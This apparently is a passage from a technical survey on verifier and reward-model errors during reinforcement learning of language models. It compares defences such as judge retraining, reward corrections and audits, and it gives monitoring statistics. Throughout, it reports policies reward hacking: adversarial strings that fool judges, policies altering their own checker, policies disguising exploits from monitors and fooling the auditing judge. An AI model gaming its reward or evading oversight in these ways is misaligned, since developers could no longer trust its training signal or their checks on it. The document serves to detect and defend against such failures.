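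Hong and colleagues report that VerifyRM's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed around 89.7% throughout training, varying by less than half a point. This is good evidence against severe forgetting, but it doesn't show that the verdicts were consistent. Two versions that each misjudge 10.3% of answers could disagree on up to 20.6% if they share no mistakes. Counting the changed verdicts would show how much the boundary had moved.

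Cooper's loss could also move the boundary without changing the order of the scores. A pair with scores of 2 and −2 has the same loss as a pair with scores of 5 and 1. With a threshold of 0, the verifier would reject the wrong answer in the first pair and accept it in the second. This matters less in Cooper, which compares scores within a group, than in a verifier that gives binary verdicts. Updates to a binary verifier should also train on each answer's label separately, as VerifyRM's initial training did.

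Label errors are another risk because the verifier learns them. Math-Verify's precision was 96% on the VerifyBench mathematics answers, half of which were correct. If only 10% were correct and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be 72%, so more than a quarter of the positive examples would be wrong. On hard problems, where few answers are correct, Cooper could therefore teach the verifier to accept mistakes. People or an independent judge should check a sample of the positives at each level of difficulty.

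Updating the verifier also makes rewards from before and after the update hard to compare. If the average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the policy may have improved or the verifier may have become more lenient. Rescoring a stored set of responses with both versions separates the two effects. Individual policy updates in GRPO are less affected because GRPO compares responses only within a group, as long as the same verifier version scores the whole group. Systems that generate and score responses in parallel have to enforce this.

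A more cautious schedule than Cooper's keeps the verifier fixed for a block of steps while the developer trains a replacement on newly labelled rollouts mixed with older examples. The developer then compares the replacement with the current version on the fixed set and on fresh answers, and switches only if the replacement introduces few new mistakes and meets both error limits. This schedule gives the policy longer to find a weakness in the verifier, but the developer tests every change to the reward before using it.

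### Retraining on discovered errors

A developer can target a verifier's known weaknesses by searching for wrong answers that it accepts and training it to reject them. Cooper's negative examples don't target these weaknesses.

Li, Wu and Liu's *AdvJudge-Zero*, which Gupta and Joshi describe, reports the most direct test of this inside reinforcement learning. Without protection, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs that became fixed within about 170 steps. Li, Wu and Liu then searched the judge's output distribution for short strings that made it accept wrong answers, and fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten runs, the mean number of false positives fell from 655 to 42 and the median from 168 to 40. Fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets.

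The unprotected mean is far above the median because a few runs produced most of the false positives. Empty outputs accounted for 88% of the false positives. A rule that rejects empty answers before they reach the judge would have blocked these with almost no extra compute. Retraining is more useful for mistakes that a simple rule cannot describe.

The repaired judges were still vulnerable to a new search, which found strings with false-positive rates of 8.75% to 31%. Before repair, searched strings had exceeded 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, although Gupta and Joshi describe those figures as an upper bound. They don't explain the remaining failures. Perhaps retraining teaches the judge to reject the discovered strings and others like them, while a new search on the repaired judge finds strings that still work. The lower success rate suggests that the judge learned something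 general.

A policy could still earn reward from a string that works 9% of the time by using it only on problems it can't solve. The developer should therefore repeat the search and the retraining until new errors are rare, and include correct answers in each round so that the judge doesn't simply become stricter.

Another study that Gupta and Joshi review, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a judge on truncated responses labelled as incorrect. False positives from known trick phrases fell to 0.1%, but the test used fixed responses, so it doesn't show which tricks a policy would find during training.

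### Correcting the update instead of the verifier

A developer who knows how often the verifier errs may be able to leave it unchanged and adjust the training update instead. Cai and colleagues propose two such corrections. Let *v* be the verdict, 1 or 0, and let *F* and *M* be the false-positive and false-negative rates. As before, *J* is 1 − *F* − *M*.

The backward correction replaces the verdict with an estimate of the true reward:

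$$\hat r = \frac{v-F}{J}$$

With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, *J* is 0.7. An accepted answer gets a reward of (1 − 0.1)/0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.14. A correct answer then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, the same as with an exact check.

The correction becomes unstable when the verifier is poor. For example, if *F* is 50% and *M* is 40%, then *J* is 0.1 and the two values become +5 and −5. The rewards are still right on average, but each one is very noisy.

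The forward correction avoids the division. It multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by *M* if the verifier accepts the response and by *M* − 1 if it rejects it. For a correct answer, the average multiplier is

$$(1-M)M + M(M-1) = 0$$

For a wrong answer, it is

$$FM+(1-F)(M-1) = -J$$

On average, then, the method lowers the probability of wrong answers and does not directly change the probability of correct ones. Because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, correct answers still become more likely. The method needs only the false-negative rate.

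Cai and colleagues estimate the rules' false-negative rate during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to TinyV, and they smooth the estimate across steps with a moving average. Suppose the rules accept 400 of 1,000 rollouts, and TinyV rechecks 60 of the 600 rejected and accepts five. Scaling up to all 600 gives 50 missed answers and a false-negative rate of 50/450, or 11%. If TinyV also accepts 5% of wrong answers, however, the expected estimate rises to about 16%. The method also counts every answer the rules accept as correct.

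With this estimate, the forward correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than rules alone across four policies, averaged over six benchmarks. In the earlier test with format-dependent errors, the policy scored 17.6 without correction, 31.2 with the backward correction, and 31.9 with the forward correction.

These gains may not come from knowing the error rates. As explained earlier, random errors weaken the average update but don't change its direction, so the direction needs no correction. The forward multipliers equal the verdict minus (1 − *M*), and subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the expected update. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the constant still matters with finite batches and the limits that GRPO places on each update. The backward correction subtracts the average corrected reward of the other responses in the group. This cancels *F*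 and leaves only a division by *J*, which has much the same effect as a higher learning rate.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel these corrections, so both methods omit that step. This changes training in ways unrelated to the verifier's error rates. When the rules reject a whole group, for example, GRPO makes no update, but the forward correction with *M* at 10% gives every response a multiplier of −0.9. In Cai and colleagues' robustness test, the true false-negative rate was 20%, and results changed little when they supplied values from 10% to 30%, which also suggests that the results don't depend mainly on the exact rate. A run with the same changes to GRPO and an arbitrary constant in place of the estimated rate would show how much the estimate adds.

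Neither correction can fix errors tied to particular answers, because both give every accepted answer the same value. If a faulty reference makes the verifier accept 24 and reject 12, the corrected update still favours 24. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhu and Kang tried the forward correction on wrong references that matched the policy's own mistakes, it failed even when given the true error rates. Nobody has tested either correction against an exploitable false positive.

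### Selective control through audits

Moya and colleagues use the term selective control for making accepted mistakes less likely without also making correct answers less likely. Since the verdicts alone can't guarantee this, as explained earlier, they add audits, in which a trusted source labels some of the accepted responses as correct or wrong.

The obvious way to use the audits is to lower the probability of the responses found to be wrong. But correct and wrong solutions often share most of their text, so this can make correct responses less likely too. Projected audit correction removes the part of the adjustment that would interfere with the reward. Let *g* be the direction of parameter change that most increases the average reward, and let *h* be the direction that most increases the probability of the audited mistakes. The correction added to the normal update is

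$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{h\cdot g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

where λ sets its strength. Because *u* is perpendicular to *g*, it doesn't change how fast the reward is rising at that moment. The reward is the probability of a correct answer plus the probability of an accepted mistake, so any reduction that *u* makes in mistakes has to appear as an equal increase in correct answers.

Suppose the reward is rising by 0.010 per step, with 0.004 from correct answers and 0.006 from accepted mistakes. If a correction lowers the growth in reward from mistakes by 0.009, that reward falls by 0.003 per step, while the reward from correct answers rises by 0.013 and the total still rises by 0.010. A correction of only 0.005 would slow the growth in mistakes but not reverse it.

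The guarantee assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer and that the audits cover every accepted mistake the policy makes. It also assumes infinitely small training steps, whereas real ones are finite. Moya and colleagues tested the method under less ideal conditions by training Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct, so copying the hint earned a full reward.

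After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted response was audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter were.

The recovery is striking, but the task suited the method. All the accepted mistakes came from the same shortcut, so auditing some of them showed what the rest looked like. Mistakes that differ from problem to problem would probably need more audits. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses also takes a lot of labelling. A run with 8,192 rollouts per step, half of them accepted, would need 1,024 audits per step. Only an automatic judge could do that many, and the correction would then inherit the judge's errors.

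If a trusted verifier is practical for part of the run, developers could use it directly. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues alternated the flawed check in their decimal-sum task with an exact one. Using the exact check every ten steps led to a delay instead of a permanent plateau, but preventing collapse required using it every two steps. Even then, the policy kept producing the rewarded keyword.

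### Comparing the methods

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each with one task or a few models. No method has worked against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. The table shows which errors each method was tested against.

| Method | Errors in the tests | Main cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
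| Rules, then TinyV | Correct answers that rules miss | 6% longer training steps | Unknown false-positive rate; the policy can still exploit the model |
| HERO | Correct answers that rules miss; groups with identical verdicts | A 7B reward model scores every response | No audit reward over a long run |
| Cooper | Exploitation of a frozen verifier | Training a second model and rewriting one solution per problem | Only 0.5 points better than rules; no test against a frozen hybrid |
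| Retraining on found errors | Trick strings and empty answers | A new search and fine-tuning in each round | Newly found strings still work 9% to 31% of the time |
| Backward and forward corrections | Random errors; false negatives tied to format | Estimating error rates | Cannot distinguish one accepted answer from another |
| Projected audit correction | One shortcut that works on every problem | Labels for a quarter or more of accepted answers | Guarantee assumes complete audits and no false negatives |
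| Alternating with an exact check | Planted keywords and near misses | An exact check on 10% to 50% of steps | The policy keeps producing the trigger |

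## Monitoring the verifier during a training run

No defence tested so far stops every kind of verifier error, so a developer also has to measure the errors during training. Earlier runs are a poor guide to when a policy will start exploiting loopholes. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming tasks with known loopholes and noted the step at which half of the rollouts first exploited one. When they used five runs of a recipe to predict the median step in five more, the average error was still 24%. Runs with more rollouts per problem reached that step sooner, but a policy that already used the loophole often before training did not always do so. Because the timing is hard to predict, audits should continue until the run ends.

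### What to record at each checkpoint

Each audit needs three sets of answers:

- **Stored answers with known labels.** If any of their verdicts change, the verifier itself has changed, perhaps through a library update.
- **Fresh rollouts on a fixed set of problems.** If the verifier's software is the same, changes here come from the policy.
- **Fresh rollouts on the current training problems.** These show the error rates in the rewards that the policy is receiving.

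An audit every 25 to 50 steps is a reasonable start. With the batch size that Huang and colleagues used, 50 steps produce about 410,000 rollouts. At each checkpoint, an independent judge could label 400 accepted and 400 rejected answers without seeing the verifier's verdicts. The developer then calculates both error rates with the stratified method described earlier.

The same labels can also be used to measure the gap between the training reward and the audit reward, as well as the verifier's calibration. Both rewards should come from the same rollouts, since the averages of two separate samples of 1,000 would typically differ by about 0.02 by chance. For calibration, if accepted answers have an average probability of 0.97 but only 94.5% are correct, the verifier has become overconfident about the answers it rewards.

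Recall is harder to track by answer type. If intervals make up 5% of the rejected answers, a sample of 400 labeled rejections will include only about 20 intervals. Even if none of those 20 is correct, up to 14% of all rejected intervals could be correct. The developer can combine labels from several checkpoints or label extra rejected intervals.

### Real improvement or verifier drift

A small reward gap does not prove that the verifier is accurate. If *b* is the base rate of correct answers, and *F* and *M* are the false-positive and false-negative rates, the gap is

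$$\text{training reward} - \text{audit reward} = (1-b)F - bM$$

The two kinds of error cancel. The table shows three invented ways for the training reward to rise from 0.42 to 0.50.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Policy solves more problems | Policy learns accepted formats | Policy exploits the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 60.5% | 50% | 50% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 20% | 4% | 20% |
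| False-positive rate | 4% | 4% | 4% | 20% |
| Audit reward | 0.50 | 0.605 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reward gap | −0.08 | −0.105 | 0 | 0 |

The gap disappears when the policy exploits the verifier and is widest when the policy really improves, so a developer who watched only the gap would draw the wrong conclusion. In the failed runs by Huang and colleagues, however, false acceptances far outnumbered missed correct answers, so the gap did work as a warning, reaching about 0.2 on general science questions.

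The best evidence that the policy is really improving is a rising audit reward on the fixed problems while the false-positive rate stays level. Higher scores on a benchmark with integer answers would be further evidence, because rules can check those answers almost perfectly. If the training reward rises but the audit reward does not, the false-positive and false-negative rates show whether the policy has learned to format its answers better or to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

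### Testing whether an error rate has changed

Suppose 8 of 400 audited acceptances are wrong at one checkpoint and 22 of 400 at a later one. The shares are 2.0%, with a 95% interval of 1.0% to 3.9%, and 5.5%, with an interval of 3.7% to 8.2%. The intervals overlap slightly, but overlapping intervals do not rule out a significant difference. Pooling the samples gives 30 errors in 800, or 3.75%, so the standard error of the difference is

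$$\sqrt{0.0375\times0.9625\times\left(\tfrac{1}{400}+\tfrac{1}{400}\right)} = 0.0134$$

The observed difference of 0.035 is 2.6 standard errors. If the true rate had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur about 0.9% of the time. But samples of 400 are small enough that, if the true rates were 2.0% and 5.5%, this test would miss the change about a quarter of the time at the usual 5% significance level.

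Repeating the test creates the opposite problem. Over 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The chance is somewhat lower if every test uses the same early checkpoint for comparison. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) discusses the same increase in false alarms when developers test repeatedly as labels arrive. It uses "anytime-valid" tests, which keep the false-alarm rate below a set limit no matter when the developer stops. A cruder remedy is to divide the 5% by 20 and require a probability below 0.25%, a threshold the example does not meet. The developer could then label 400 new acceptances from each of the two checkpoints and test only those, at the 5% level again because this is a single planned comparison.

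Even a confirmed rise in the share of accepted answers that are wrong doesn't prove that the verifier has become less accurate, because that share also depends on the base rate. Recall is 95% throughout the table.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later: harder problems | Later: more false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60% | 34.5% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| Share of answers accepted | 58% | 35% | 60% |
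| Wrong share of accepted answers | 2.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

If the training set moves on to harder problems, the share of rewarded answers that are wrong can almost triple while both of the verifier's error rates stay the same. A higher false-positive rate can also increase this share. Labels on rejected answers help the developer tell the two causes apart, because they allow estimates of the base rate of correct answers and the false-positive rate. The threshold may need to rise in either case, but harder problems alone give no reason to search for an exploit.

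### Cheap warning signals

Developers can calculate some signals from every batch and use them to trigger an early audit. Only the last signal in the table measures correctness directly, and it needs an auditor.

| Signal | Harmless explanation | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden rise in reward | The policy has learned the answer format | Slow exploitation |
| Change in response length | Harder problems need longer solutions | A trick confined to the final answer |
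| Same final answer to many problems | Many problems have that answer | Meaningless strings that differ each time |
| Model accepts more answers that rules reject | The policy writes correct answers in new forms | Wrong answers that the rules accept |
| Auditor rejects more of the newly accepted answers | Few real improvements remain | Mistakes that the auditor shares |

The reward can keep rising until the end of a failing run, as it did with the weak judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The problem may also still be there after an alarm stops. Gupta and Joshi describe policies with access to their own checker that tried to alter it, failed, stopped trying and later succeeded.

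Response length can both rise and fall during a run. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to predict which of two research ideas would do better. Late in one run, responses became very long and the reward dropped. Then responses shrank to nine tokens and the reward recovered. The paper calls this reward hacking because the policy had stopped reasoning. But the reward depended on the final label and the format, so an audit of the answers alone might have found nothing wrong.

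Repeated answers are a reliable sign of complete collapse. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which 94% of outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". To avoid false alarms, the developer should compare how often the policy gives an answer with how often it appears among the references. If 2 is the reference for 4% of problems but the policy's answer to 12%, the responses that answer 2 need checking. This comparison would have caught the lone symbols in the run by Huang and colleagues but not the random strings. Tracking the share of answers that the rules can't parse would help catch both.

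Developers can use disagreements between the rules and the model to choose which answers to label. Ray distinguishes between two rates. The exploit-candidate rate is the share of answers that a loose verifier accepts and a strict one rejects. The exploit rate is the share of answers that are wrong but still earn a reward. A rise in the exploit-candidate rate may only mean that the rules are rejecting more correct answers.

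To track newly accepted answers, the developer finds the problems in the fixed set whose answers the verifier rejected at the last checkpoint and accepts now, then calculates the share of these answers that the auditor rejects. The counts also matter, because the share can rise without any increase in the number of errors. If 5 of 100 new acceptances are wrong early in training and 5 of 20 are wrong later, the share rises from 5% to 25%.

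The rubric study also tested a signal that needs no external judge. The researchers put the grading criteria in the policy's prompt, sampled ten responses per question, and measured how much less probable those responses became without the criteria. Within each run, this measure correlated with the reference judges' scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of those scores. An equivalent for answer verifiers might put the reference answer in the prompt, but the policy could copy it, so the result may not hold there.

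### Responding to an alarm

An easily measured signal should trigger more labelling, and a confirmed change in an error rate should trigger a response that the developer chose before the run.

| Audit finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Stored answers get different verdicts | Pause and restore the previous verifier version |
| Only the base rate has fallen | Recalibrate and, if necessary, raise the threshold |
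| More false positives with one cause | Pause, return to an earlier checkpoint, repair and retest the verifier |
| More false positives with no common cause | Raise the threshold or fall back to rules while labelling more answers |
| Lower recall on one type of answer | Add rules or training examples for that type |
| People side with the verifier against the auditor | Correct the auditor and recalculate the rates |

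Repairing the verifier may not be enough unless the developer also restores an earlier policy. *Chart-RVR* (2025) trained models to explain their reasoning about charts and rewarded longer reasoning, which some policies padded with line breaks. The paper warns that this can cause a sudden collapse from which the policy never recovers. The last checkpoint that passed an audit may already use the trick occasionally, so the developer should search the stored rollouts for its first appearance and restart from a checkpoint saved before then.

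Falling back to rules removes the model's false positives immediately, but rules also miss some correct answers. How many they miss depends on the answers. On the general science data described earlier, Math-Verify recognised only 47% of the correct ones. Rules could miss more in the middle of a run if the policy has learned to write answers in forms that only the model accepts.

Whether a higher threshold would help depends on the scores of the audited mistakes. If 15 of the 22 wrong acceptances and 30 of the 378 correct ones scored below 0.95, raising the threshold to 0.95 would remove 68% of the errors and 8% of the correct acceptances. If 20 of the 22 wrong acceptances scored above 0.99, the same change would remove at most two errors.

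After repairing the verifier, the developer can rescore the stored rollouts to find out when the false rewards began and how many the policy received. Rescoring doesn't undo the updates, so training has to resume from the restored checkpoint. The developer has to generate new rollouts rather than reuse the old ones with corrected rewards, because the policy would have written different answers after the first corrected update.

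Deng and colleagues warn that policies can learn to disguise an exploit from the monitor if the developer adds the auditor's verdict to the reward. If audit labels influence training, the developer needs a separate source of labels to measure the result.

### When the auditor is wrong

An auditor cannot detect mistakes that it shares with the verifier. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o both to select the training data for their tuned judge and to calculate the audit reward. The judge's failures were obvious enough that GPT-4o still caught them, but it would have missed any subtle mistake the judge had learned from it. In addition, their human check of GPT-4o used answers from other models, not from the policy late in training.

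Adding more judges helps less than it seems. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the source of the panel result mentioned earlier, found a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. It also warns against counting every vote as a separate observation. When three judges label 400 answers, the sample size is still 400.

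The policy may also learn answers that mislead the stronger judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of open-ended writing in which policies trained with reasoning judges also fooled the "gold" judge that evaluated them, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. A reference answer leaves less room for persuasion, but a wrong formula that looks equivalent could fool both judges. The audit reward would then rise with the training reward.

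An auditing agent that knows nothing about the training judge may help. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, such an agent flagged all six runs that had exploited the judge. They don't report how often the agent flagged healthy runs.

### Where human labels are worth their cost

People should label the answers on which the verifier and the auditor disagree, plus a random sample of those that both accept. The disagreements are few and directly affect the estimated error rates, while the answers that both accept may include errors that both missed. A smaller sample is enough for the answers that both reject, drawn mainly from answer types where both may be too strict.

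A developer can also use human labels to correct the auditor's estimate, a method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose the auditor checks 5,000 accepted answers and marks 4.0% wrong. People label a random 400 of them and find that the auditor wrongly flagged six and missed two, so it overcounted by 4 in 400, or 1.0 percentage point. The corrected estimate is 3.0%, with a standard error of 0.76 points. The 400 human labels alone would have given 3.0% with a standard error of 0.85 points. Adding the 5,000 model judgments therefore improved precision only as much as about 100 extra human labels would have, because the auditor's mistakes were nearly as common as the errors it was counting. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* cites a general result that this kind of correction saves at most half of the labels if the judge is no more accurate than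 the model it evaluates.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) extends this approach to continuous monitoring. A model judges every answer, and a random procedure sends some to human reviewers within a fixed long-run budget. The resulting intervals remain valid whenever the developer stops. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, 2026) also selects which items to send to the model. In simulations, combining the two sources saved most when both cheap model judgments and selective human checks were useful. When one source was clearly more cost-effective, the method came close to using that source alone.

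Human labels are most efficient when used to compare two versions of a verifier. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) explains that a paired comparison depends only on the cases where the outcomes differ. Suppose an old and a new version disagree on 240 of 10,000 stored rollouts, with exactly one of them right each time. If people find that the new version is right on 150 and the old one on 90, the new version makes 60 fewer errors, a difference of almost four standard errors. Labels on the other 9,760 would not change the comparison, although the developer would need some of them to estimate either version's error rates.

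### What to report

Every stored reward should carry an identifier for the verifier version that produced it. A version consists of the model's weights, prompt, sampling settings and output limit, the answer-extraction code, the rule library and its settings, the threshold and calibration, and the written specification. Li and colleagues treat correctness as a versioned contract and also recommend reporting when the verifier changes.

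In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for training studies. The table applies the protocol's main items to the run in which Huang and colleagues trained a policy on DeepScaleR with their tuned judge.

| Theme | Reported | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Names of the rules and judge; the judge's prompt and training | Rule library version, extraction settings, judge's output limit |
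| Verifier error | Precision and recall on another model's answers; tests with 13 classes of worthless answers | Both error rates, with intervals, on the policy's own answers at the start and end; rate of invalid responses |
| Training | Audit reward at each checkpoint; scores at the best checkpoint | A table of final scores; repeated runs; success rate over several attempts |
| Evaluation | Separate results for six benchmarks | A policy from another model family; runs with random and format-only rewards; a contamination test |
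| Data and release | A public code repository | An audit of the reference answers; the stored verdicts |

The extraction settings matter because two configurations of the same rule library, Math-Verify, disagreed on half of the rewrites in Xin's audit. Naming the library is therefore not enough to specify the reward. Gupta and Joshi's list also omits the auditor's own error rates, which readers need to interpret an audit.

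The successful xVerify run is also hard to interpret without the missing error rates. At step 450, its training reward was 0.5244 and its audit reward was 0.5232. If GPT-4o's labels were right, a verifier with almost no errors could produce that gap of 0.0012, but so could one that accepted 5% of wrong answers and rejected 4.3% of correct ones. Labelling 400 accepted and 400 rejected answers from that checkpoint would distinguish these two cases.
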